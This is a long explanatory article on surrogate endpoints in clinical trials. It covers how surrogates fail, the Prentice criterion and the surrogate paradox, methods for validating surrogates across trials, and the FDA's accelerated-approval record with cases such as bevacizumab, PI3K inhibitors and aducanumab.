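|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| 10 and 2 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| 15 and 3 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 8.0% |

The forecast still ranks the treated patients correctly and gets the differences between them exactly right, but its estimate of each patient's risk is off by the same 7.1 points. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know the actual level of risk. A million more records of untreated patients would make the estimate of the 0.3 more precise but would provide no information about the 7.1, because none of those patients took the drug.

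Removing eight beats an hour lowers this patient's risk by 2.4 points, so any off-target harm above 2.4 points makes the drug worse than no treatment. To measure that harm, researchers have to run a trial that counts deaths among people who take the drug, which is the kind of trial they were using the surrogate to avoid.

### How surrogates fail

In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets classified surrogate failures by the causal pathways that connect the disease, the treatment and the outcome. In some cases the surrogate is not on any pathway to the outcome. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and pregnant women with low CD4 counts are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. The drug interleukin-2 can raise the count. Fleming and Powers argue, based on biology rather than a trial, that giving it late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus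 in the mother's blood drives both her CD4 count and the risk of transmission. They would rather measure the amount of virus or, better still, count infected babies.

A disease can also harm patients through several pathways, only one of which involves the surrogate. A treatment that acts mainly on that pathway will look better than it is. A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines with a control. SmithKline Beecham's vaccine produced more antibodies against two of the bacterium's proteins, but it cut cases by only 58 percent, compared with 85 percent for Aventis Pasteur's. Fleming and Powers think the most likely reason is that the Aventis vaccine also provoked immune responses to other parts of the bacterium, which the two antibody tests did not measure.

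The surrogate can miss a real benefit if the treatment works through a different pathway. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their white blood cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers testing gamma-interferon considered using bacterial killing as the main outcome because, according to the National Academies' record of Fleming's talk, they were reluctant to give half the children three placebo injections a week for a long trial. They counted infections instead, and the drug reduced serious infections by 70 percent with no detectable effect on bacterial killing. A trial that relied on the biomarker would have led them to abandon an effective drug. Fleming didn't know how it worked, but guessed that it might kill bacteria at a level too low to detect or help cells take up antibiotics.

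Encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib belong to the remaining category in the 1996 scheme, off-target effects. These effects can do harm even when the surrogate lies on the main pathway of the disease and the treatment improves the surrogate.

Fleming and Powers add that researchers often don't know how large an improvement patients need, or when they need it. Reteplase and alteplase dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. An hour after treatment, blood flowed normally in 51 percent of patients on reteplase and 37 percent on alteplase, and reteplase was still ahead at 90 minutes. Yet in a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43 percent of those given reteplase died within 30 days, compared with 7.22 percent of those given alteplase. When researchers went back to the earlier study, they found that at 30 minutes blood had flowed normally in only 27 percent of patients on reteplase, compared with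 39 percent on alteplase. Perhaps the first half hour matters most, although nobody proposed this until after the mortality results.

### The Prentice criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice worked out when a test of a treatment's effect on a surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the outcome. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy what statisticians now call the Prentice criterion:

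P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Statisticians also write this as Y ⊥ T | S, which means that once the surrogate's value is known, learning whether the patient received the treatment does not change the forecast of the outcome. The invented drug fails this test. Among patients with two premature beats an hour, the risk is 0.6 percent for the untreated and 7.7 percent for the treated.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* uses three diagrams to explain the idea behind the criterion. The treatment's effect on survival may pass entirely through the surrogate, pass partly through it, or be unrelated to it even though the treatment changes both. Prentice wanted a way to tell from data which of these situations applies.

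Researchers can check the criterion only in a trial that has already measured the outcome in people taking the treatment. They also have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome after accounting for the surrogate, and a small trial that fails to detect such an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

More fundamentally, comparing patients with the same surrogate value undoes the randomization. A patient with two abnormal beats an hour on the drug may have had ten without it, whereas a patient with two on placebo probably has a healthier heart. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* reviews this problem and cites Marshall Joffe and Tom Greene's objection that the criterion ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Judea Pearl made the related point that sorting patients by their surrogate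 values is not the same as setting those values by experiment.

Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, construct a case in which the criterion holds for the wrong reason. With the constants left out, their model is:

S = T + W + noise

Y = S − 2T − 4W + noise

Higher values of the surrogate S and the outcome Y are better, and W is a hidden trait that raises the surrogate but damages the outcome. The treatment raises everyone's surrogate by 1, which improves the outcome by 1, but it also does 2 units of direct harm, so everyone ends up 1 unit worse off. When a treated and an untreated patient have the same surrogate value, the drug accounts for part of the treated patient's value, so that patient has on average half a unit less of the harmful trait. This difference improves the outcome by 2 units, exactly offsetting the direct harm. The two patients therefore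 do equally well on average, and the criterion holds.

In this model the surrogate is negatively correlated with the outcome, so a researcher who relied on the correlation would correctly predict that the drug does harm. A researcher who knew from laboratory work that raising the surrogate helps, and who saw that the criterion held, would wrongly recommend the drug.

Fleming made a similar point about net effects in his talk. Suppose a diabetes drug reduces heart attacks and strokes by exactly as much as its effect on blood sugar predicts. It may still have an off-target benefit and an off-target harm that cancel out, and these might not cancel out for the next drug in the class.

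The criterion also concerns groups, so it can hold even when a treatment harms many individuals. In another example from Ma and colleagues, half of the patients with a poor surrogate value do well, as do three quarters of those with a good one, whether or not they received the treatment. The treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never harms anyone. The share of patients who do well rises by 3 percentage points because the treatment helps 26.5 percent of patients and harms 23.5 percent. Ma and colleagues mention warfarin as a real case, since it prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but causes fatal bleeding in some of them.

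### Perfect correlation, wrong answer

Some researchers believed that surrogates failed only because their correlation with the outcome was too weak. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, refuted this with a graph of two straight lines. Take a surrogate and an outcome for which lower values are better, and suppose they are exactly proportional in each group of a trial:

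control group: Y = b₀ × S

treated group: Y = b₁ × S

The correlation within each group is 1. Each group's average outcome is its slope multiplied by its average surrogate value. A treatment that lowers the average surrogate from S₀ to S₁ still raises the average outcome if b₁/b₀ is greater than S₀/S₁. For example, if the surrogate falls from 10 to 8 but the slope rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the outcome worsens from 3 to 4. A researcher who measures only the surrogate cannot estimate the slopes. The invented heart drug is a variation in which the two lines are parallel and 7.1 points apart.

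Slopes can differ even if the surrogate is a necessary step towards the outcome. Adenomas are growths in the bowel, and some of them turn into cancer. Two trials published in 2003 found that aspirin reduced adenomas. Baker and Kramer assumed for the sake of argument that every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma. The risk of cancer is then a product of three numbers:

risk of cancer = ω × π × φ

Here ω is the probability of having an adenoma, π the probability that it is a dangerous type, and φ the probability that a dangerous adenoma becomes cancer. A trial that counts adenomas measures only ω. If aspirin prevented mainly the harmless ones, π would rise as ω fell, and the number of cancers might not change.

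Baker and Kramer used a real example, finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate. In a large prevention trial, 18.4 percent of men on finasteride developed prostate cancer, compared with 24.4 percent on placebo, a reduction of about a quarter. But 6.4 percent of the finasteride group had high-grade tumours, the kind most likely to kill, compared with 5.1 percent of the placebo group. If only high-grade tumours were fatal, and equally so in both groups, the drug would have raised deaths from prostate cancer by about a quarter.

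The trial had no useful data on deaths at that point, and the reversal did not happen. In 2019, Phyllis Goodman and colleagues reported 42 deaths from prostate cancer in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group (hazard ratio 0.75, 0.50 to 1.12). Finasteride probably made high-grade tumours easier to find, because a needle biopsy samples a larger share of a smaller prostate. Tumour grade is itself a surrogate for death, and in this trial it wrongly suggested that finasteride would lead to more deaths from prostate cancer.

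The surrogate gives the right answer if the two lines coincide, which is the Prentice criterion drawn as a graph. It also works if researchers can predict both lines from earlier trials. Baker and Kramer thought researchers could rarely do this, since each new treatment is likely to have its own line.

### The surrogate paradox and its three routes

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the worst kind of failure its name, the surrogate paradox. They defined it with average causal effects, where ACE(T→S) is the difference in the average surrogate between giving everyone the treatment and giving it to nobody. If higher values are better, the paradox occurs when:

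ACE(T→S) > 0, ACE(S→Y) > 0 and ACE(T→Y) < 0

Under the causal definition of the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps patients, yet the treatment harms them. Doctors rarely know what improving the surrogate does by itself, so many researchers use a looser definition that replaces the second condition with a positive correlation between surrogate and outcome. Ma and colleagues' model with the hidden trait, for example, meets the causal definition but not the looser one.

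In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise. The simplest is a direct effect, in which the treatment harms patients without acting through the surrogate. The invented heart drug is an example, and torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone may be another.

Confounding can also make a good predictor wrong about a treatment. A hidden trait may raise both the surrogate and the chance of a good outcome, so the two are correlated even if changing the surrogate does nothing. A useless treatment can then look good, as with CD4 counts. For a treatment to do harm only through the surrogate, raising the surrogate must itself be dangerous, and people with naturally high values must be healthy enough to hide the danger. This is one possible explanation for the haematocrit trial results. In the sales example, set-up sessions could put reluctant customers off renewing,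 and the records of keen customers would hide this.

The treatment may also improve the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another. Chen and colleagues made up an example of a drug that restores a normal heart rhythm, and Yin, Liu and colleagues reproduce its probabilities in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). In this example, a hidden trait divides patients into two types, here called hardy and vulnerable.

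| | Hardy (70% of patients) | Vulnerable (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 2% | 98% |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Survival with an abnormal rhythm | 98% | 0% |
| Survival with a normal rhythm | 99% | 98% |

The drug corrects the rhythm of nearly all the hardy patients, who barely benefit. It disturbs the rhythm of about a fifth of the vulnerable ones, who die. Across all patients, the share with a normal rhythm rises from 30.8 to 93.0 percent, and a normal rhythm improves survival by an average of 30.1 points. Multiplying these two effects gives a predicted survival gain of almost 19 points. Survival actually falls from 97.4 to 92.5 percent, even though the drug has no off-target effect. The probabilities are deliberately extreme, chosen to prove that such a reversal is possible. Yin and colleagues show that the multiplication would be correct if the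 drug's whole effect passed through the surrogate and no hidden trait influenced both surrogate and outcome.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

VanderWeele also gave conditions that are enough to exclude the paradox. Among people who are alike in every trait that affects both the surrogate and the outcome, a better surrogate must never worsen the average outcome. The treatment must also never worsen the average outcome at a given surrogate value, and it must never make good surrogate values less likely. No trial can verify all these conditions, because some of the traits are unknown. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports that VanderWeele proposed that researchers instead judge how likely each of the three routes is. If a direct harm, confounding and a mismatch between the people affected are all improbable, researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate.

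A different set of conditions, which goes back to work by Yue Wang and Jeremy Taylor in 2002 and by Zhenguo Wu and colleagues in 2011, does not mention hidden traits. Let m₀(s) be the average outcome among untreated patients whose surrogate value is s, and m₁(s) the average among treated patients with that value. The paradox cannot occur in a randomized trial if:

1. for any threshold, at least as large a share of treated as untreated patients have a surrogate value above it;
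2. m₀(s) never falls as s rises; and
3. m₁(s) is at least as high as m₀(s) for every s.

Condition 3 means that treated patients do at least as well as they would if m₀ described their outcomes. Conditions 1 and 2 mean that applying m₀ to the treated group's higher surrogate values gives an average at least as high as the untreated group's average outcome. So a treatment that meets all three conditions cannot lower the average outcome. The invented heart drug meets conditions 1 and 2 (with the directions reversed, since fewer beats are better) but fails condition 3 at every number of beats.

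Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that researchers can test all three conditions in a completed study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, but by then they already know whether the treatment did harm. They need reassurance about the new study, which has no outcome data. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a treatment that fails one of them may still be beneficial.

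| Condition | Data needed to test it | Can a new trial without outcomes test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment raises surrogate values across the range | Surrogate in both groups | Yes |
| Untreated patients with better surrogates do better | Outcomes in untreated patients | Only by borrowing from an older study |
| Treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones with the same surrogate value | Outcomes in treated patients | No |
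| No hidden trait affects both surrogate and outcome | Every relevant trait | No |

Yin and colleagues looked for the strongest conclusion that researchers could reach without outcomes in treated patients. They assumed that researchers would have surrogate values from both groups of the new trial, outcomes in untreated patients from an older study, and an estimate of how much the surrogate itself affects the outcome. They also assumed that the treatment can affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and that the surrogate and outcome each have only two possible values, good or bad.

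Under those assumptions, the paradox is impossible if the surrogate's effect on the outcome exceeds the smaller of two quantities. In the rhythm example, the smaller quantity is the share of treated patients with an abnormal rhythm (7.0 percent) plus the share of untreated patients who have a normal rhythm and survive (30.2 percent), which totals 37.2 percent. The effect of a normal rhythm on survival is only 30.1 percentage points, so the data cannot rule out harm.

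Below the threshold, more patients or better statistics would not show whether the treatment helps or harms. Yin and colleagues give two sets of hidden probabilities that produce exactly the same available data. The treatment improves the outcome by 14 percentage points under one set and worsens it by 10 under the other.

They then applied the method to the ACCORD blood pressure trial, with outcomes from an older British study. The treatment could have lowered ten-year survival by as much as 33 percentage points or raised it by as much as 17. They could have ruled out harm only if a normal blood pressure raised survival by about 69 points, but they estimated the benefit at little more than 1. Blood pressure is one of the best-supported surrogates in medicine, and fewer patients died in the SPRINT trial when treated to a lower target. The method's failure to rule out harm is therefore a reason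 to doubt that any surrogate for a fairly uncommon outcome could pass a test with so few assumptions, not evidence that lowering blood pressure is dangerous.

### New patients and new treatments

A surrogate that worked in one trial may fail in the next because the patients are different or because the surrogate's relationship to the outcome has changed. Machine-learning researchers call the first covariate shift and the second concept shift. A new drug can cause concept shift even in the same patients.

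Hsiao and colleagues propose measuring how much m₀ and m₁ could change before a conclusion based on them fails. They estimate both curves from a completed study, then generate many alternative curves that differ from the estimates by a limited amount. For each pair of curves, they use the surrogate values in the new trial to calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome. The share of these effects that are negative is called the "resilience probability", a confusing name because a high value means that the paradox is more likely. The surrogate deserves more trust if the only curves that produce harm are very different from the estimates.

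The estimated chance of harm depends heavily on how much researchers assume off-target effects vary between drugs. In the invented heart example, the fall in premature beats lowers risk by 2.4 points. Suppose the off-target effects of similar drugs average zero and follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 1 point, a new drug has a less than 1 percent chance of doing net harm. If it is 3 points, the chance is about 21 percent. Researchers can't tell from one earlier study which standard deviation is right, so they have to choose one.

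*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) uses several completed studies to estimate the variation. The method fits one average curve for treated patients and another for untreated patients, then measures how far individual studies depart from each. It then simulates outcomes for the new trial, for instance 500 times, and counts how often the treatment does harm. Hsiao and Parast applied it to schizophrenia trials.

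This replaces a guess with data, but it assumes that the new study resembles a random draw from the same family as the old ones. That is plausible for a familiar drug in a new country, but much less so for a drug that works in a new way. A researcher who fitted the model to statin trials and applied it to torcetrapib would probably have calculated a small chance of harm, because no statin trial included a drug that raised aldosterone.

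Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, plan for the worst case instead. No patient is both treated and untreated in the same trial, so nobody can observe whether the people whose surrogate improved most are also those whose outcome improved most. Liu and colleagues consider a range of possible answers consistent with the data and rescale the surrogate to predict individual benefit as well as possible under the least favourable one. If the data are compatible with larger improvements in the surrogate going with smaller benefits, the rescaling shrinks towards zero, which effectively ignores the surrogate. This caution weakens predictions when the surrogate is reliable.

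Liu and colleagues' method can also adjust for a new population by giving more weight to the trial patients who resemble it. It assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way in both populations, so it can handle covariate shift but not a new drug. They illustrate it by using kidney function at 18 months as a surrogate for kidney function at two years, a much smaller extrapolation than predicting survival from a heart recording.

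Researchers can now measure thousands of candidate surrogates at once, such as the activity of every gene in a blood sample. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) screen them across several trials in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*. For each candidate, they calculate the probability that a randomly chosen treated person has a better surrogate value than a randomly chosen untreated one. They subtract this from the corresponding probability for the outcome and look for candidates where the difference stays close to zero from trial to trial.

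Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting the range of differences to expect in a new, similar trial, as well as the uncertainty about the average. A surrogate that overstates the benefit in half the trials and understates it in the other half could look perfect on average and still be misleading in the next trial. They mainly applied their method to finding genes that predict the antibody response to flu vaccines. That response is itself a surrogate for protection against flu, so a gene that predicted it perfectly could still poorly predict who avoids flu.

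## How often do surrogates mislead, and how do regulators respond?

CAST and torcetrapib are well known because they went wrong. A drug that lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes as expected rarely becomes a case study, so the famous failures don't show how often surrogates mislead. To estimate that, researchers have to take a full list, such as every cancer drug the FDA approved on a surrogate in a given period, and count what later trials found. Fewer than half of those cancer drugs have been shown to help patients live longer or better. For most of the others, trials found no benefit or have not settled the question. Evidence that a drug shortened lives is much rarer.

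### Testing a surrogate across many trials

Researchers validate a surrogate by collecting many randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, such as survival. For each trial, they plot the treatment's effect on survival against its effect on the surrogate. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on survival. Researchers usually measure this closeness, called the trial-level association, with R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects account for. R² runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The method is less strict than the Prentice criterion because the surrogate need not account for a treatment's whole effect. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* reports that VanderWeele considered it perhaps the most promising of four ways to evaluate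 surrogates.

A surrogate can predict very well which patients will survive and still have almost no trial-level association. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives an example from breast cancer, where some patients who take drugs before surgery have no visible tumour left by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining tumour had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so a treatment that cleared more tumours was hardly more likely to delay relapse. Patients whose tumours disappeared may have had more treatable cancers to begin with. Doctors may also give stronger treatment after surgery to patients with remaining tumour, which narrows the difference in outcomes. This later treatment can weaken the trial-level association even if clearing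 the tumour does lengthen life.

Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better surrogate in HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-promoting protein. In eight trials of treatment after surgery, with 21,480 patients, its R² for survival was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00). About a fifth of these patients relapse or die within 6 years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

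Saad and Buyse (2020), in *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, describe the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that should lead to a statistically significant effect on the outcome. This measure is more practical than R², which does not show how large an effect on the surrogate researchers need before they can predict longer survival. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* adds that there is no obvious value at which R² becomes high enough.

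Suppose earlier trials of a cancer treatment fit this line, where HR is a hazard ratio and the last term is the margin of error for a new trial:

log(HR for death) = 0.8 × log(HR for relapse or death) ± 0.15

If a new drug has a hazard ratio of 0.75 for relapse or death, the line predicts a hazard ratio of 0.79 for death, with a range from 0.68 to 0.92. Because the whole range is below 1, researchers can predict a benefit. The threshold for doing so is a hazard ratio of 0.83 for relapse or death, where the top of the range reaches 1. If the range were twice as wide, the threshold would be 0.69, and researchers could no longer predict a benefit for this drug.

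*Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* reports an R² of 0.92 and a threshold hazard ratio of 0.88 for chemotherapy after lung cancer surgery. A similar treatment would have to reduce the rate of relapse or death by at least 12 percent before researchers could predict longer survival. Because a small trial may overestimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a cautious researcher would want the whole confidence interval below the threshold.

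Agencies that need a yes-or-no answer have set cut-offs anyway. The German institute that assesses medical treatments considers a surrogate reliable if the lower confidence limit of the correlation is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper limit is 0.70 or less, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. The HER2-positive result would narrowly miss the German standard for reliability, because the lower limit of its correlation is about 0.82. Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap*, from a February 2026 meeting, describes a looser target in US cancer research, an R² near 0.7 with a lower limit above 0.5.

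A validated surrogate can also become less reliable as treatment changes. Progression-free survival is the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies. In advanced colorectal cancer, its R² for survival was 0.98 in ten older chemotherapy trials with 1,744 patients, but 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) in 22 later trials with 16,762 patients. By then, more drugs were available to patients whose tumours had grown, and the drugs being tested worked in new ways. The Institute for Progress still cites colorectal cancer as a disease in which progression-free survival is highly predictive, but that holds only for the older treatments.

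DeMets and colleagues give similar figures for checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. Across 24 randomized trials, the effect on survival had a correlation of 0.57 with the effect on tumour shrinkage and 0.42 with the effect on progression-free survival. Both estimates had very wide uncertainty intervals. The benefits of these drugs can appear long after an early scan.

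### Surrogates that worked

Colon cancer recurrence is one of the best-validated surrogates in medicine. In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues pooled 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery, with 20,898 patients. About 80 percent of relapses came within three years, and 91 percent of patients who relapsed in that time had died by five years. In 23 of 25 treatment comparisons, disease-free survival and overall survival led to the same conclusion. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* notes that the surrogate is valid for stage III disease, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Saad and Buyse find the evidence less convincing for stage II disease, which has not spread to them. They also warn that patients now live longer after a relapse, so trials may need six to eight years of follow-up to confirm a survival benefit.

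The evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate comes from a much wider range of drugs. A 2016 analysis of 123 trials with about 614,000 participants found that each 10-point fall in systolic pressure reduced major cardiovascular events by a fifth and deaths by 13 percent. The trials included several drug classes that lower pressure in different ways, so some other property of one class is unlikely to explain the result.

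Even so, blood pressure is not a reliable way to rank one drug against another. In 2000, investigators in a large US trial stopped treatment with doxazosin because patients taking it developed heart failure about twice as often as those taking an older drug, a diuretic. Average systolic pressure in the two groups differed by only about 3 mm Hg.

For HIV, the amount of virus in the blood (viral load) proved a better surrogate than the number of CD4 cells. A 1997 trial of 1,156 patients compared two older drugs with the same two plus indinavir, which blocks an enzyme the virus needs. Adding indinavir suppressed the virus far more effectively and reduced the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11 to 6 percent, and deaths alone from 3.1 to 1.4 percent. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* lists viral load among the surrogates that regulators in the United States and Europe accept.

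CD4 count failed as a surrogate in two trials reported in 2009, which gave interleukin-2 to HIV patients already on antiviral drugs. In the larger trial, with 4,111 patients, the interleukin-2 group averaged about 160 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre than patients on antiviral drugs alone, but had no clear reduction in serious illness or death. Unlike antiviral drugs, interleukin-2 raises the count without suppressing the virus.

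### Counting the failures

US law requires the FDA to publish the surrogates it has accepted. Its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* includes both validated surrogates and those that can support only accelerated approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that the table has more than 200 entries but doesn't grade the evidence behind them, even though companies use it to help design trials.

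In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a team led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach looked for published analyses that pooled clinical trials on 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. The team found none for 22 of the surrogates. By the Institute for Progress' count, only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations with patients' outcomes.

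Most of these surrogates are untested, at least in public, so it would be wrong to conclude that 34 of the 37 mislead. The FDA may also have unpublished analyses. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) quotes Wallach asking the agency to summarize the evidence for each surrogate or make clear when no studies exist.

Researchers have tested surrogates more thoroughly in cancer, with discouraging results. In 2015 Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected 65 published trial-level correlations between a cancer surrogate and survival. They rated 34 of the correlations low, 16 medium and 15 high.

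Three recent studies tracked what happened to cancer drugs after the FDA granted them accelerated approval. The studies count indications, meaning one drug for one use, because the FDA may approve the same drug for several cancers.

| | Liu and colleagues | Naci and colleagues | Tibau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in | 2013–2017 | 2012–2020 | 1992–2022 |
| Indications | 46 | 90 | 166 |
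| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 51 | 102 |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| Still awaiting a decision | 7 | 23 | 34 |
| Benefit shown | 20 (survival or quality of life) | 27 (survival) | 34 (survival)* |

*Counted only among the 102 converted indications.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at indications with more than five years of follow-up and found that 43 percent had shown a benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) found a survival benefit for 30 percent, using a narrower definition of benefit that did not count improvements in quality of life.

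Of the other 63 indications in the study by Naci and colleagues, trials had found no survival benefit for 30, and the effect on survival was unknown for 33, so the 63 cannot all be counted as failures. Some of those trials had no comparison group, and others had not run long enough. A trial can also miss a real benefit if patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows.

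But the indications with unknown effects are probably less promising than average, because a long wait for confirmation is weak evidence that a drug doesn't extend survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that drugs with a survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for other drugs that converted.

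Harm appeared much less often than a lack of benefit. Naci and colleagues estimated that treatment shortened patients' life expectancy in 4 of the 90 indications. They used the best estimate from each trial whether or not it was statistically significant, so some of these four results may be due to chance. They also assumed no effect where survival data were missing, which could hide other harms.

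These percentages do not apply to surrogates in general. Accelerated approval is for surrogates that nobody has fully validated, so drugs approved on a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, should benefit patients more often. The cancer results may not carry over to other diseases, which accounted for only 50 of the 206 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, according to AJMC. The counts also leave out drugs that failed before approval, such as torcetrapib.

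Trials with surrogate endpoints also tend to report larger effects. *Treatment effect bias in randomised controlled trials using surrogate outcomes* (Ciani and Taylor, 2011) made a preliminary comparison. The full study, published in 2013, compared 84 trials with a surrogate as the main outcome against 101 that measured outcomes important to patients. The apparent benefit was about 47 percent larger in the surrogate trials (ratio of odds ratios 1.47, confidence interval 1.07 to 2.01). The two groups tested different treatments, so the surrogates may not explain the whole gap. A treatment can also have a large effect on a surrogate and a smaller but real effect on patients, as statins do.

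Part of an early result may be luck. Regulators approve drugs that have done well, so the approved ones include some whose first results were unusually good. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* (Wallach, Ciani and colleagues, 2018) covers trials that had supported approval and later trials of the same drug and the same surrogate. Such pairs could be found for only 27 of 90 indications. For yes-or-no surrogates, such as whether a tumour shrank, the benefit was 50 percent larger in the approval trials (ratio 1.50, interval 1.01 to 2.23, from 12 pairs). For surrogates measured on a continuous scale, there was no average difference across 31 pairs.

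### Bevacizumab

Bevacizumab blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. In a trial of 722 women with advanced breast cancer, adding it to chemotherapy extended median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in 2008. Median overall survival barely differed, at 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without. Two later trials found that the drug delayed tumour growth by only about one to three months, again with no survival benefit. The FDA revoked the approval for breast cancer in 2011.

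Dawoud, Naci and colleagues note in *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation* that an earlier analysis had found progression-free survival to be a poor surrogate in advanced breast cancer. Bevacizumab is still used for several other cancers, and European regulators kept one breast cancer combination approved. The trials did not show that bevacizumab shortened women's lives, but it caused side effects such as high blood pressure and bleeding.

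### PI3K inhibitors

PI3K inhibitors block a signal that helps some blood cancers grow. Between 2014 and 2021 the FDA approved four of them, idelalisib, copanlisib, duvelisib and umbralisib, mostly because they shrank tumours or delayed their growth. The drugs' off-target effects include severe infections and inflammation of the liver, lungs and bowel.

In 2016 the maker of idelalisib stopped several trials that combined it with other drugs. In three of them, 7.4 percent of patients on idelalisib had died, compared with 3.5 percent of the control groups. Duvelisib roughly halved the rate of progression or death in a trial of 319 patients with chronic leukaemia, but after five years its hazard ratio for death was 1.09 (0.79 to 1.51). Umbralisib also delayed progression, but early survival data suggested it might increase deaths, and its maker withdrew it in 2022. Copanlisib showed no excess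 of deaths, but it left the market after a confirmatory trial failed.

There is good evidence that idelalisib causes harm in those combinations, but the evidence against the other drugs is weak, and duvelisib's confidence interval includes a modest benefit. The pattern across the class still worried the FDA's advisers, who voted 16 to 0 in April 2022, with one abstention, that future drugs of this kind should need randomized trials.

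### Amyloid-lowering drugs

Aducanumab removes clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other, although the drug reduced amyloid in both. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency's own statisticians found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in those trials. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021.

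Three of the advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of aducanumab and similar drugs to patients in clinical trials. The maker abandoned aducanumab in 2024.

Amyloid still had some value as a surrogate, though critics were right that lowering it did not assure an important benefit. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months in a trial of 1,795 people with early disease. That is a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which many patients and families might not notice. Donanemab had a similarly modest effect. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. Dawoud and colleagues cite an analysis, published before the aducanumab decision, which concluded that lowering amyloid has at most a small effect on cognition, and these results agree with it fairly well.

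### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for drugs that treat serious diseases with few alternatives. A company must show that its drug affects a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw the drug for that use if the trial fails or the company never finishes it.

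Confirmatory trials often measure another surrogate. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that, for 23 of 38 drugs, every required trial had a surrogate as its main endpoint. Liu and colleagues found 48 cancer indications that had converted to regular approval, 19 because patients lived longer, 21 because tumours took longer to grow, and seven because tumours shrank. The remaining one converted despite a negative trial. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff warned that the FDA loses much of its leverage to demand further trials once an approval is converted.

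Withdrawing a drug could also take years. The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found that it barely changed the rate of premature birth, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

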